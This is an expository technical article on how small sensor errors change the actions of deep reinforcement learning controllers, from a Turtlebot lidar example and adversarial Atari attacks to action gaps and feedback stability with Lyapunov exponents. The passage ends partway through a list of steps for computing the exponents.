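# Sensitivity of deep reinforcement learning policies to small input changes in safety-critical control

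## Policies, observations and what sensitivity means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. A training algorithm adjusts the network until the scores are high. Researchers have trained controllers for wheeled robots, drones, walking machines and cars this way. In many of these controllers, a change in a sensor reading too small to matter to a human operator can produce a large change in what the controller does. This can cause an accident in a vehicle or a plant, so engineers and regulators want to know how large the effect is, what causes it and how far it can be limited.

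### A robot that steers by lidar

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a wheeled research robot less than 20 cm in every dimension. The robot has to reach a target in an unfamiliar arena without a map. Its lidar has seven laser beams, spaced 30° apart across the half-circle ahead, and each measures the distance to the nearest object in its path, up to one metre away. At every time step the robot either moves forward 5 cm or turns 30° left or right on the spot.

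The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the position of every obstacle. The *observation* is the nine numbers the controller receives, which are the seven lidar distances and the angle and distance to the target. The observation can miss part of the state even when every sensor works perfectly. For example, an obstacle may stand between two beams and go undetected, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes for a similar robot. The three moves are the *actions*, and the *policy* is the learned function from observation to action.

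After each step the scoring rule gives a *reward*. Amir and colleagues used

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target at step $t$, with an extra +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. Progress earns reward, and every step costs a little. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, and the *discount factor* γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less:

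$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose distances are in metres and the target is 50 cm straight ahead with nothing in the way. Ten forward steps earn 0.149 each, and the tenth adds the bonus of 1. The total is 2.49, or about 2.34 with discounting. Training searches for a policy with a high average return, but the formula does not reward the policy for treating two nearly identical observations alike.

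### How a network represents a policy

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Turtlebot network has nine inputs, two layers of 16 units and three outputs. Its 483 adjustable numbers make it tiny by current standards. Amir and colleagues chose the smallest size that still performed well because small networks are easier to check.

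The three outputs are scores for forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If forward scores 2.31 and left scores 2.28, the robot drives forward, just as it would if left had scored −50. Some training algorithms, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), produce policies that output probabilities over the actions instead. Amir and colleagues trained these policies as usual and then treated them as deterministic.

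Other policies have continuous actions. The robot policy in *Verification-Guided Shielding* outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, which the robot applies together. A common variant treats the outputs as the centre of a bell curve and draws the action from it. Continuous actions change by degree rather than switching between options, so the natural measure of sensitivity is how far the action moves for a given input error.

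### Perturbations and budgets

A *perturbation* is a small change δ to the observation, so that the policy receives $o + \delta$ instead of $o$. The *perturbation budget* ε is the maximum size of δ, measured by a norm, which combines the changes to all the inputs into one number. The two most common norms are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single input. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

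The size of an input error depends on the norm used to measure it, so a perturbation budget ε is hard to interpret unless its norm is given. With inputs in metres, an error of 2 cm on all seven lidar beams has an L-infinity size of 0.02 and an L2 size of $0.02 \times \sqrt{7} \approx 0.053$. An error of 5 cm on one beam alone measures 0.05 under both norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 therefore allows only the seven-beam error, while an L2 budget of 0.05 allows only the single-beam error. The gap between the norms widens with the number of inputs. A perturbation that uses the full L-infinity budget on every input has an L2 size of 3ε for nine inputs and 84ε for an 84-by-84-pixel grey image.

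The size of ε also means little without units. Amir and colleagues scaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is 2 cm on a lidar beam but 7.2° on the angle to the target. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) shows how poorly a single ε can suit a real set of sensors. The experiment added a constant offset to one input at a time of a PPO policy for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An offset of 0.4 on the torso's angular velocity cut the average total reward from 3,548 to 415, while the same offset on the torso's angle left it at 3,584. A uniform budget of 0.4 allows both offsets despite this difference, and most published experiments use uniform budgets.

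### The true state stays where it is

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended it to cover faulty observations. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, adds two things: a set $B(s)$ of permitted false readings for each state $s$, usually all those within ε of it, and an *adversary* ν, a function that picks one reading from the set. One step then runs as follows:

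$$\hat{s}_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy π chooses its action from the false reading $\hat{s}_t$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s_t$. An error in a car's GPS affects the car's motion only through the steering, which may then send the car into a wall.

For the Turtlebot, the nine readings replace $s$. The lidar is at the centre of the robot, so the robot touches an obstacle when the measured distance is still 13.5 cm. Suppose a policy always turns away when the beam ahead reads 18.5 cm or less. At a true distance of 17 cm it would turn if the reading were correct, but with an error of 2 cm the lidar reads 19 cm and the policy selects forward. The robot then advances 5 cm and hits the obstacle.

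The SA-MDP differs from two older models with similar names. A *robust* Markov decision process varies the physics, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, but leaves the observations correct. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) assigns a fixed probability to each observation in each state, which suits ordinary noise but cannot express a worst case. Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much return a policy can lose in an SA-MDP, in terms of how far perturbations can shift its action probabilities.

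The adversary is a way to test what the most damaging permitted error would do, and it need not represent a person. The damage does not always come from the neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the policy for a small grid maze is a lookup table that is optimal when observations are correct. An adversary that may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly sends the agent into traps and keeps it from the goal. One cell is a large error in a small maze, so the example provides little evidence about tiny perturbations, but it does show that making the network smoother cannot fully solve the problem.

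### Four questions in one word

"Sensitivity" can mean that the action changes, that the trajectory (the sequence of states that follows) diverges from the one the robot would otherwise have taken, that the return falls, or that the system breaks a safety limit. Each of these outcomes does not necessarily lead to the next, as the Turtlebot shows.

When the target is directly behind the robot, a slight error in the measured angle can switch the action from left to right. If later readings are correct, the robot keeps turning in the direction it started. After six turns of 30°, it faces the target from the same position and at the same time as it would have without the error, so the two trajectories meet again despite the opposite turns.

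If a pillar stood halfway between the robot and the target, a perturbation could send the robot round the right side instead of the left. The two paths would separate widely, but as mirror images they would have the same number of steps and the same return. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in simulation. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies trained with the Dreamer V3 algorithm produced trajectories that separated exponentially from almost identical starting points (a positive *Lyapunov exponent*), while the rewards converged. The states kept circling within a region where rewards were high. On a harder task, a simulated two-legged walker, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005° substantially altered the total reward. Young and Pugeault perturbed the body once and did not alter the sensor readings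 directly, so their result describes the *closed loop* of policy and body together and does not directly test sensor error.

A policy's return can fall without any breach of safety. A robot that keeps turning right and left on the spot hits nothing, but it never reaches its target. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, looping forever gives a discounted return of −0.1, compared with 2.34 for the clear run to the target. Amir and colleagues used a verifier, a program that searches all inputs in a given range for a violation, and found inputs that start a left-right loop in 214 of 260 PPO policies.

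The reverse case, in which input errors raise the return but make the policy less safe, is the dangerous one. If the operator requires 18.5 cm of clearance and lidar errors lead the robot to cut a corner at 16 cm, it arrives sooner and earns a higher return but breaks the rule. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, measured this effect on a simulated car whose reward is for running fast and whose *cost* counts violations of a speed limit and a boundary. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, perturbations chosen to cause violations raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.16 to 184, against a permitted 5. Perturbations chosen to minimise reward cut it to 497, with a cost of zero. A test team that tracked only the return would have missed the violations and flagged the perturbations that caused none.

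For the same reason, good training results are weak evidence of safety. Amir and colleagues kept only policies that reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. Of those 780 policies, 752 had at least one input in the permitted range that would make the robot drive into an obstacle it could have avoided. The verifier checks every combination of readings, however unlikely, so this figure does not show how often the robot would crash. Some methods therefore treat the outcomes separately. *CROP* (2021), for example, gives one guarantee that the action in a given state will not change and another, harder to obtain, that the total reward will not drop below a stated level.

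### Noise, bias and attack

Three kinds of error can fit within the same budget but have very different effects. Random noise changes at each step, so the errors partly cancel and the policy can often recover from a mistake a moment later. Systematic error stays the same, so a badly calibrated lidar that always reads 2 cm too long keeps pushing the robot the same way. Chen and colleagues added offsets of this kind to the Hopper's inputs. A deliberate attacker chooses the most harmful reading at each step. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) formalizes this distinction by defining one version of the problem in which the deviation for each state and action stays fixed over time and another in which it can depend on the policy's memory of past observations.

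A worst-case result covers all three as long as the error stays within the budget, but ordinary noise often exceeds it. Suppose each lidar beam has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A single reading is off by more than 2 cm about 4.6% of the time, but with seven beams, at least one is off by that much in roughly 28% of scans. A guarantee for an L-infinity budget of 2 cm would not cover those scans. Worst-case figures can also overstate the risk from random noise, which may almost never produce the one combination of errors that an attacker would pick.

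### Certificates and approvals

In research on control policies, a *certificate* is a mathematical or statistical guarantee under stated assumptions, for example that no perturbation within ε changes the action at a given observation. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of certification methods, which prove stability by constructing a function that satisfies certain inequalities. These methods need access to the system's equations or the controller's structure. Regulators often have access to neither, so the paper models a regulator who watches recorded runs of a robot, scores them against written rules and tells the designer what to improve.

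The law uses "certificate" in another sense. The European Union's basic aviation regulation defines it as "any certificate, approval, licence, authorisation, attestation or other document" that results from an assessment of compliance (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *Article 1*, 2018). That is an *approval*, a decision by a regulator or operator that a system may be used. A proof that no lidar error of up to 2 cm can make the Turtlebot drive into an obstacle would be a certificate in the researchers' sense. Whoever grants the approval would still have to judge whether 2 cm is the right figure for that lidar and what to do about obstacles that stand between the beams.

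## Why a small input change can flip or swing an action

A 2 cm sensor error can leave a policy's action unchanged at one observation and reverse it at the next. This is partly because errors add up across inputs and grow from layer to layer. The effect also depends on how close the scores of the competing actions are, whether the best behaviour changes abruptly at that point, and which parts of the network's response were left undetermined by training. The evidence on these causes is uneven because most experiments used video games, where the policy's input is an image.

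### Many tiny changes add up

In one of the first demonstrations, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). Each policy received the last four screens as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs between 0 and 1. Some of the policies came from DQN (deep Q-network), which learns a *Q-value* for each action and picks the action with the highest. The Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The other policies came from TRPO and A3C, which learn probabilities over the actions.

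The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken the policy's preference for its current action, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 (the L-infinity budget) cut the score by half or more. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on this scale, so rounding would erase such a change. The result shows how sensitive the networks were, but nobody could deliver this attack through an ordinary 8-bit camera.

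A single linear unit shows why such small changes can matter. Its output is the sum of its inputs $x_i$ multiplied by weights $w_i$. The most harmful perturbation moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so nothing cancels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 28,224 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (one brightness level), the chosen perturbation moves the output by 28,224 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.1. If each pixel instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, or about 0.007. The chosen perturbation therefore changes the output by 168, or $\sqrt{28{,}224}$, times as much. For $n$ inputs, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ when all weights have the same size and smaller otherwise.

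A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Huang and colleagues note that the linear pieces are often surprisingly large, which is why a linear calculation so reliably finds harmful directions in which to change the input.

Working independently at the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared crafted and random perturbations on an A3C policy that played Pong from 42-by-42 images (1,764 pixels). Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and noise of up to 0.05 did a lot, while crafted perturbations worked at 0.001. The harmful noise was therefore about 50 times as large as the crafted perturbations, compared with the factor of 42 from the linear argument. The match is rough because the noise was always positive and so also brightened the image.

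By the same arithmetic, the effect is much smaller for a robot with few sensors. With 17 inputs, a typical number for a simulated walking robot, the advantage over random noise is at most $\sqrt{17}$, or about fourfold. With the Turtlebot's nine inputs, it is at most threefold. But policies with few inputs can be sensitive for other reasons. Chen and colleagues ruined the Hopper's performance by changing a single input, so small changes adding up across inputs can't explain that result.

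Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, found action flips in cart-pole, where the policy balances a pole using a few numbers for position and motion. When crafted errors affected 10% of readings, a DQN policy took the same action as it would have on clean readings in only 62% of steps. With 20% of readings affected, this fell to 10% of steps. There were more mismatches than affected readings, so these figures do not give a flip rate per error. They do show that flips can happen without thousands of inputs, so other causes must account for most flips in small sensor-based policies.

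### Gain multiplies through layers

The *gain* of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, measured here in the L2 norm. A ReLU never stretches a change, so only the weight matrices count. For a network $f$ with three of them, like the Turtlebot's, with gains $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$,

$$\|f(o+\delta) - f(o)\|_2 \le L_1 L_2 L_3\, \|\delta\|_2.$$

The product of the layers' gains is an upper bound on the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Moderate gains can quickly multiply into a large one. A unit that adds up nine inputs with weights of 1 has a gain of 3, and three layers with that gain can multiply an input change by up to 27. If distances are in metres, a 2 cm error on one lidar beam could then move a score by up to 0.54.

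The product of the layers' gains is only an upper limit on amplification. The network reaches it when each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.1. If the second layer weights the two results by 3 and 0.1, an error in the first input grows ninefold. If the weights are 0.1 and 3 instead, an error in either input shrinks to 0.3 of its size, although both layers still have a gain of about 3. Amplification is therefore possible, but only measurements on a trained network can show how much occurs, since the number of units alone does not determine it.

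In policies with continuous actions, this slope determines how far the action swings. If a speed command runs from −1 to 1 and the slope is 27 per metre, a 2 cm error changes the command by 0.54, about a quarter of its range. At 100 per metre, the policy behaves much like a switch, because the same error can take the command from full reverse to full speed ahead.

### Small gaps between scores

A policy that picks the highest-scoring action keeps the same action until another action's score overtakes it, then switches abruptly. Zhang and colleagues show this for DQN with a measure of how much the action probabilities change, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. For such a policy, the measure is always exactly 0 or 1. Because the action changes only at these switches, the gradient of a DQN policy's choice is zero at almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore had to convert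 the scores into smooth probabilities before their attack could compute a harmful direction in which to change the input.

How close a policy is to a flip depends on the *action gap*, which Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Let $a^*$ be the chosen action, $a$ a rival and $g(o) = Q(o,a^*) - Q(o,a)$ the difference between their scores. Suppose that near $o$ this difference changes by at most $L$ per unit of input change. A perturbation δ can then reduce it by at most $L\|\delta\|$:

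$$g(o+\delta) \ge g(o) - L\|\delta\|.$$

The rival cannot overtake as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g(o)}{L}.$$

Yang and colleagues prove this condition for Q-networks, using the smallest ratio over all rival actions. Under the L-infinity norm, $L$ is the largest value of the sum of the absolute slopes for the individual inputs. Many inputs and high layer gains can each raise $L$, which makes flips easier, as a small gap does.

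The Turtlebot scores of 2.31 for forward and 2.28 for left differ by 0.03. If this gap can change by at most 1.5 per metre of lidar error, no error below 2 cm can flip the action from forward to left. If left had scored −50, the limit would be about 35 metres, far beyond the lidar's one-metre range. An error above the limit may or may not flip the action, depending on the error's direction.

Gaps tend to shrink as a controller makes decisions more often. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved this for systems that evolve smoothly in time. Let δt be the length of a control step, $r(s,a)$ the reward per second, $F(s,a)$ the rate at which the state changes and $V(s)$ the value of the state. Then

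$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\, V\big(s + F(s,a)\,\delta t\big).$$

When δt is small, the state hardly moves during one step, whatever the action. Subtracting the same expression for another action $b$ leaves, to a first approximation,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \approx \delta t\,\big[\,r(s,a) - r(s,b) + \nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a) - F(s,b)\big)\big].$$

The bracketed term does not depend on δt. If it equals 2, the gap is 0.2 at 10 decisions per second, 0.04 at 50 and 0.002 at 1,000.

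This would be harmless if the scores were exact, because the slope of the gap would shrink in the same proportion as the gap and the ratio $g/L$ would stay the same. But a network's approximation error does not necessarily shrink with the time step. An error of 0.05 in the gap leaves the ranking intact at ten decisions per second but can reverse it at fifty. If the error also varies between neighbouring observations, the policy switches back and forth even though the better action has not changed.

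Experiments support the link between short time steps and poor decisions. Tallec and colleagues tested DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions. With shorter steps, it performed worse on two simulated running robots and less consistently on a pendulum, while the cart-pole results were too noisy to show any effect. They did not test PPO, TRPO or A3C. Bellemare and colleagues used a simulated bicycle that required 100 decisions per second. They stored action values on a grid whose cells each covered 36° of the direction to the goal, although a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.18°. The standard method at first produced policies that circled the goal forever. A variant that lowers the values of inferior actions, widening their gap from the best action, soon reached the goal. Both experiments studied errors in the learned values and did not perturb the observations.

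Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found further signs that learned action rankings are fragile. In Atari games, a single training update changed the highest-scoring action in about 9% of states for one DQN-type algorithm and 6% for another. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states late in training, after the score had stopped improving. Widening the gaps between action scores reduced the changes substantially, and replacing the deep network with a linear model reduced them sharply. This evidence is indirect, because an update changes the weights while a sensor error changes the input, but in both cases a slight shift in the scores is enough to reverse the ranking.

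A flip that is easy to cause often loses little return. By definition, the true action gap is the return lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally from then on. With a gap of 0.03, the Turtlebot loses about a fifth of what it earns from one step towards the target. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) uses this idea in a training method that gives little weight to possible flips between actions with similar Q-values. The reasoning depends on the network's Q-values being accurate. If a network scores a collision course just 0.03 below a safe turn, the flip is as easy as before, but the loss is severe.

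Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the harm from a perturbation depends heavily on its timing. They attacked policies for five Atari games only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst. Perturbing an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as perturbing all of them. In Pong, flipping the action had no effect while the ball was far from the paddle but lost the point just before contact. Kos and Song got a similar result by attacking only when the policy's value estimate was high. Perturbing about 120 frames per game this way did much more harm than perturbing 125 at regular intervals.

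Lin and colleagues' attack also shows that small gaps between the policy's preferences for different actions are only part of the explanation. The attack pushed the policy towards its least-preferred action when its preference was strongest, and still succeeded with changes of less than 0.007 per pixel. With image inputs, preferences can change sharply enough in response to small input changes to overcome a wide gap.

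### When the best policy itself jumps

Some abrupt changes in action are correct. With only three actions, as on the Turtlebot, a policy either chooses the same action everywhere or switches abruptly between actions somewhere. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes such optimal policies as dividing the state space into regions with one best action each, separated by thresholds or switching surfaces.

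The problem also arises with continuous actions. When a robot is driving towards a pillar, the best policy might steer 20° right if the robot is slightly right of the centre line, and 20° left if it is slightly left. A policy without a jump must pass through 0° somewhere in between, where it drives the robot straight at the pillar. If clearing the pillar takes at least 10° and a smooth policy can change its steering by at most 5° per centimetre of sideways position, it steers too little across a band at least 4 cm wide. On the centre line, the two routes are equally good, so a single flip between them is harmless. But an error that keeps flipping the choice could be dangerous, because the robot would make no progress towards either side.

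Time-optimal control has a different kind of jump. Suppose a cart must stop at a mark as soon as possible and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 50 cm to stop, so the best action switches from full acceleration at 51 cm from the mark to full braking at 49 cm. A rangefinder that reads 1 cm too short makes the cart stop 1 cm early, but one that reads 1 cm too long makes it stop 1 cm past the mark, which is worse if there is a wall.

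In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) list conditions under which the value function often has kinks and the best policy may be discontinuous. These include minimising time, leaving out a penalty on control effort, operating at a limit on the state or the action, and switching between modes, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground.

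The optimal value can also jump, as in Tallec and colleagues' example of swinging a pendulum upright. From some starting positions and speeds, the best policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth first, and from others it does not. The optimal value drops abruptly at the boundary between these two sets of starting states. A wrong action there reduces the return substantially even when the control step is very short, unlike a wrong choice on the pillar's centre line. A test that only counts action flips would not distinguish between these two errors.

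### What training leaves undecided

Training rewards don't distinguish between weights that produce the same outputs on the training data. Suppose two lidar beams always give the same reading in a noise-free simulator. A unit with weights of 5 and −4 on these beams then produces the same output as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. On a real robot, an error of 0.02 m on the first beam changes the first unit's output by 0.1 and the second's by 0.01. Adding independent noise with variance σ² to each beam during training would make the units' outputs differ, because the noise would add a variance of 41σ² to the first unit's output and 0.5σ² to the second's.

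A policy's response to a change in an input is even more arbitrary if that input never varied in training. For example, if a pixel is always black (zero) in training, the gradient for its weights is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. A later error in that pixel then passes through these random weights.

The reward function can also fail to discourage swings in the action. Under the Turtlebot's reward formula, a robot with continuous speed control would get the same reward for holding half speed as for alternating between full speed and standstill, provided it covered the same distance. Alternating wears out motors and gearboxes, but training won't discourage it unless the designer adds a penalty for changes in the action.

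Training can also leave a policy with unreliable outputs in states it rarely visits. Each update uses a small batch of recorded steps, just 32 in one of Schaul and colleagues' set-ups, but changes weights that affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the outputs for states outside the batch change as a side effect. Few later updates correct these changes for states that seldom appear in a batch, and a sensor error can make an ordinary state look like one of these rare states.

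If the lack of noise were the main cause, training with noise should smooth the policy. Kos and Song tested this by training their Pong policy further with either random noise or crafted perturbations. The policy became more resistant to the fast gradient sign attack, including at perturbation sizes not used in training. They also mapped the policy's actions around a single frame, moving the input along the attack direction and a random perpendicular direction. The map was a patchwork of different actions before retraining and looked even more fragmented afterwards. Part of that patchwork may be an artefact of sampling, because A3C policies choose actions at random according to their probabilities and each point on the map shows the most common of only seven draws. Even so, the maps show no sign that training with noise made the policy smoother.

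### Sensitive directions that carry over

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, asked whether each observation has its own harmful directions or many observations share them. Korkmaz computed a perturbation that flips the action in one randomly chosen state of an Atari game, then added it, at a fixed L2 size, to every observation in another episode. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same size, which was set low enough that the noise had little effect. The policies were trained with a variant of DQN.

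The table gives the damage as a percentage of the largest possible loss, which is the normal score minus the score from always choosing the worst action. Korkmaz used two methods to find the directions. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for the smallest L2 change, and the elastic-net method also favours changes to fewer pixels.

| Game | Random noise | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini-Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini-Wagner |
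|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 8 | 76 | 12 | 50 | 2 |
| RoadRunner | 3 | 96 | 65 | 82 | 92 |
| JamesBond | 4 | 61 | 2 | 91 | 30 |
| CrazyClimber | 5 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 4 |
| TimePilot | 3 | 52 | 23 | 31 | 2 |
| Pong | 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 |

How well sensitive directions carry over to other states and games depends heavily on how the attacker finds them. With the elastic-net method, a direction from a single state did at least half of the possible damage in every game, and directions from a different game did between 31% and 99%. Carlini-Wagner directions carried over much less consistently, and in three of the six games, those from another game did no more damage than random noise.

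A linear model explains why a fixed direction can work throughout a game. If the score of action $b$ is $w_b \cdot o$, adding a small multiple of $w_b$ to the observation raises that score by the same amount in every state. If $b$ is a bad choice in many important states, the same perturbation keeps doing damage. The action counts fit this explanation in some games. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, but in TimePilot only 19% did. In JamesBond, a fixed elastic-net direction did 61% of the possible damage, while a new direction computed for every state did only 10%. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards one action that stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

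Korkmaz argues that the directions carry over between games because the policies learn "non-robust features" that different games share. These are patterns that help to choose good actions in training but that a tiny change can alter. Directions taken from ordinary policies also worked on policies trained for the same game with Zhang and colleagues' method for resisting perturbations. They did 40% of the possible damage in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Shared features are a plausible explanation, but all these policies were DQN variants with game images as input, so the common design of the networks may account for some of the overlap.

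A perturbation that works without adjustment from one moment to the next resembles a constant sensor offset. On a shorter time scale, Kos and Song found that a perturbation computed every tenth frame and reused in between was as effective as a new one for each frame. A random offset is unlikely to line up with a harmful direction in an image, because its typical component along any given direction is only 1/168 of its length when there are 28,224 inputs. With nine inputs, it is a third. In a policy with so few inputs, a miscalibrated lidar can therefore shift the observation some way along the most sensitive direction, even without an attacker.

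## How feedback turns one small error into a large one

A changed action moves the robot to a slightly different position. The next reading comes from that position, and the policy responds to it with another changed action. If the policy and robot together shrink the error at each step, even a large one fades, but if they enlarge it, an error too small to measure can end in a fall. Which of these happens depends on the robot as well as the network's weights.

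### One error, four controllers

Consider a robot that has to follow a line on the floor, and let $x$ be its sideways distance from the line. Without control, this distance grows by 20% at every step. A controller reads the distance with an error $e$ of at most ε and applies a correction $u$:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -k(x + e), \qquad |e| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $x'$ is the distance one step later. The gain $k$ is the controller's sensitivity, because a reading error of 1 cm changes the correction by $k$ cm. Putting the second equation into the first gives

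$$x' = (1.2 - k)\,x - k e.$$

Suppose the robot is on the line when the sensor reads 2 cm by mistake, and every later reading is correct. With $k = 0.3$, the controller's response moves the robot 0.6 cm off the line, and the distance then shrinks by 10% per step. With $k = 1.2$, the robot moves 2.4 cm off the line and returns to it one step later. With $k = 2.1$, it moves 4.2 cm off the line, crosses to 3.8 cm on the other side, and keeps overshooting by a little less each time. With $k = 0.1$, the first move is 0.2 cm, but the controller is too weak to stop the drift, so the distance grows by 10% per step and reaches 21 cm after 50 steps.

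An error fades only if $|1.2 - k|$ is below 1, so the loop is stable only for $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. When the sensor errors continue, each step adds up to $k\varepsilon$ to the distance and carries over a fraction $|1.2 - k|$ of the distance before it. The contributions form a geometric series, which limits the lasting distance to

$$\frac{k\,\varepsilon}{1 - |1.2 - k|}.$$

The table compares this worst case with two milder ones, a constant error and independent random noise. For noise, the entry is the standard deviation of the robot's distance from the line.

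| Gain $k$ | Factor per step, $1.2 - k$ | Constant error ε | Worst errors up to ε | Random noise of standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3ε | 3ε | 0.69σ |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 1.2σ |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.1ε | 21ε | 4.8σ |

The least sensitive controller is the only one of the four that loses the line. Among the three stable ones, $k = 0.3$ has a quarter of the sensitivity of $k = 1.2$ but two and a half times its worst lasting error. The controller with $k = 2.1$ handles a constant offset well, but errors that change sign at every step increase its overshoot, and errors of at most 2 cm can keep the robot swinging 42 cm to either side. Low gain helps against random noise because a weak correction averages over many readings. The best gain therefore depends on the kind of error, and reducing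 a policy's sensitivity helps only up to a point.

A neural network's gain varies from state to state, but the same two terms appear. If the next state is $f(s, a)$ and the action is $\pi(s)$, a small difference δ between two states becomes, one step later,

$$\delta' \approx \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\right)\delta.$$

The first term is the machine's own response (1.2 in the example), and the second is its response through the policy ($-k$). A Lipschitz constant of the policy bounds only $\partial\pi/\partial s$. With several state variables, the bracketed expression is a matrix, and the effect over many steps is the product of these matrices.

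### Lyapunov exponents and how to compute them

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential growth rate of that product. If $\delta_0$ is a tiny initial difference between two states and $\delta_t$ the difference after $t$ steps,

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\|\delta_0\|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

The Lyapunov exponent for the line-following robot is $\ln|1.2 - k|$, which is 0.095 at $k = 0.1$ and −0.105 at $k = 0.3$. A system with $N$ state variables has $N$ exponents. As the system moves, it deforms a small ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the exponential rate at which one of the ellipsoid's axes grows or shrinks. The sum of the exponents is the exponential growth rate of the volume.

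Young and Pugeault classify a system as stable if the largest Lyapunov exponent and the sum of the exponents are both negative, and as unstable if both are positive. If the largest is positive and the sum is negative, they call the system chaotic, meaning that neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. The signs alone can be misleading. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable balance point also has a positive exponent, without any chaos.

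The usual way to compute the exponents goes back to Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues, and *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) sets it out in detail. Young and Pugeault applied it to trained policies as follows:

1. Start the closed loop in some state, together with $N$ copies. Displace each copy by $10^{-4}$ in a different state variable.
2. Run everything for ten steps and subtract the undisturbed state from each copy. This leaves $N$ difference vectors.
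3. Divide the length of the first vector by $10^{-4}$ and record the logarithm.
4. Remove from the second vector the part that points along the first, and record the logarithm for what remains. Treat the third vector the same way against the first two, and so on. Without this step, all the vectors would turn towards the direction of fastest growth.
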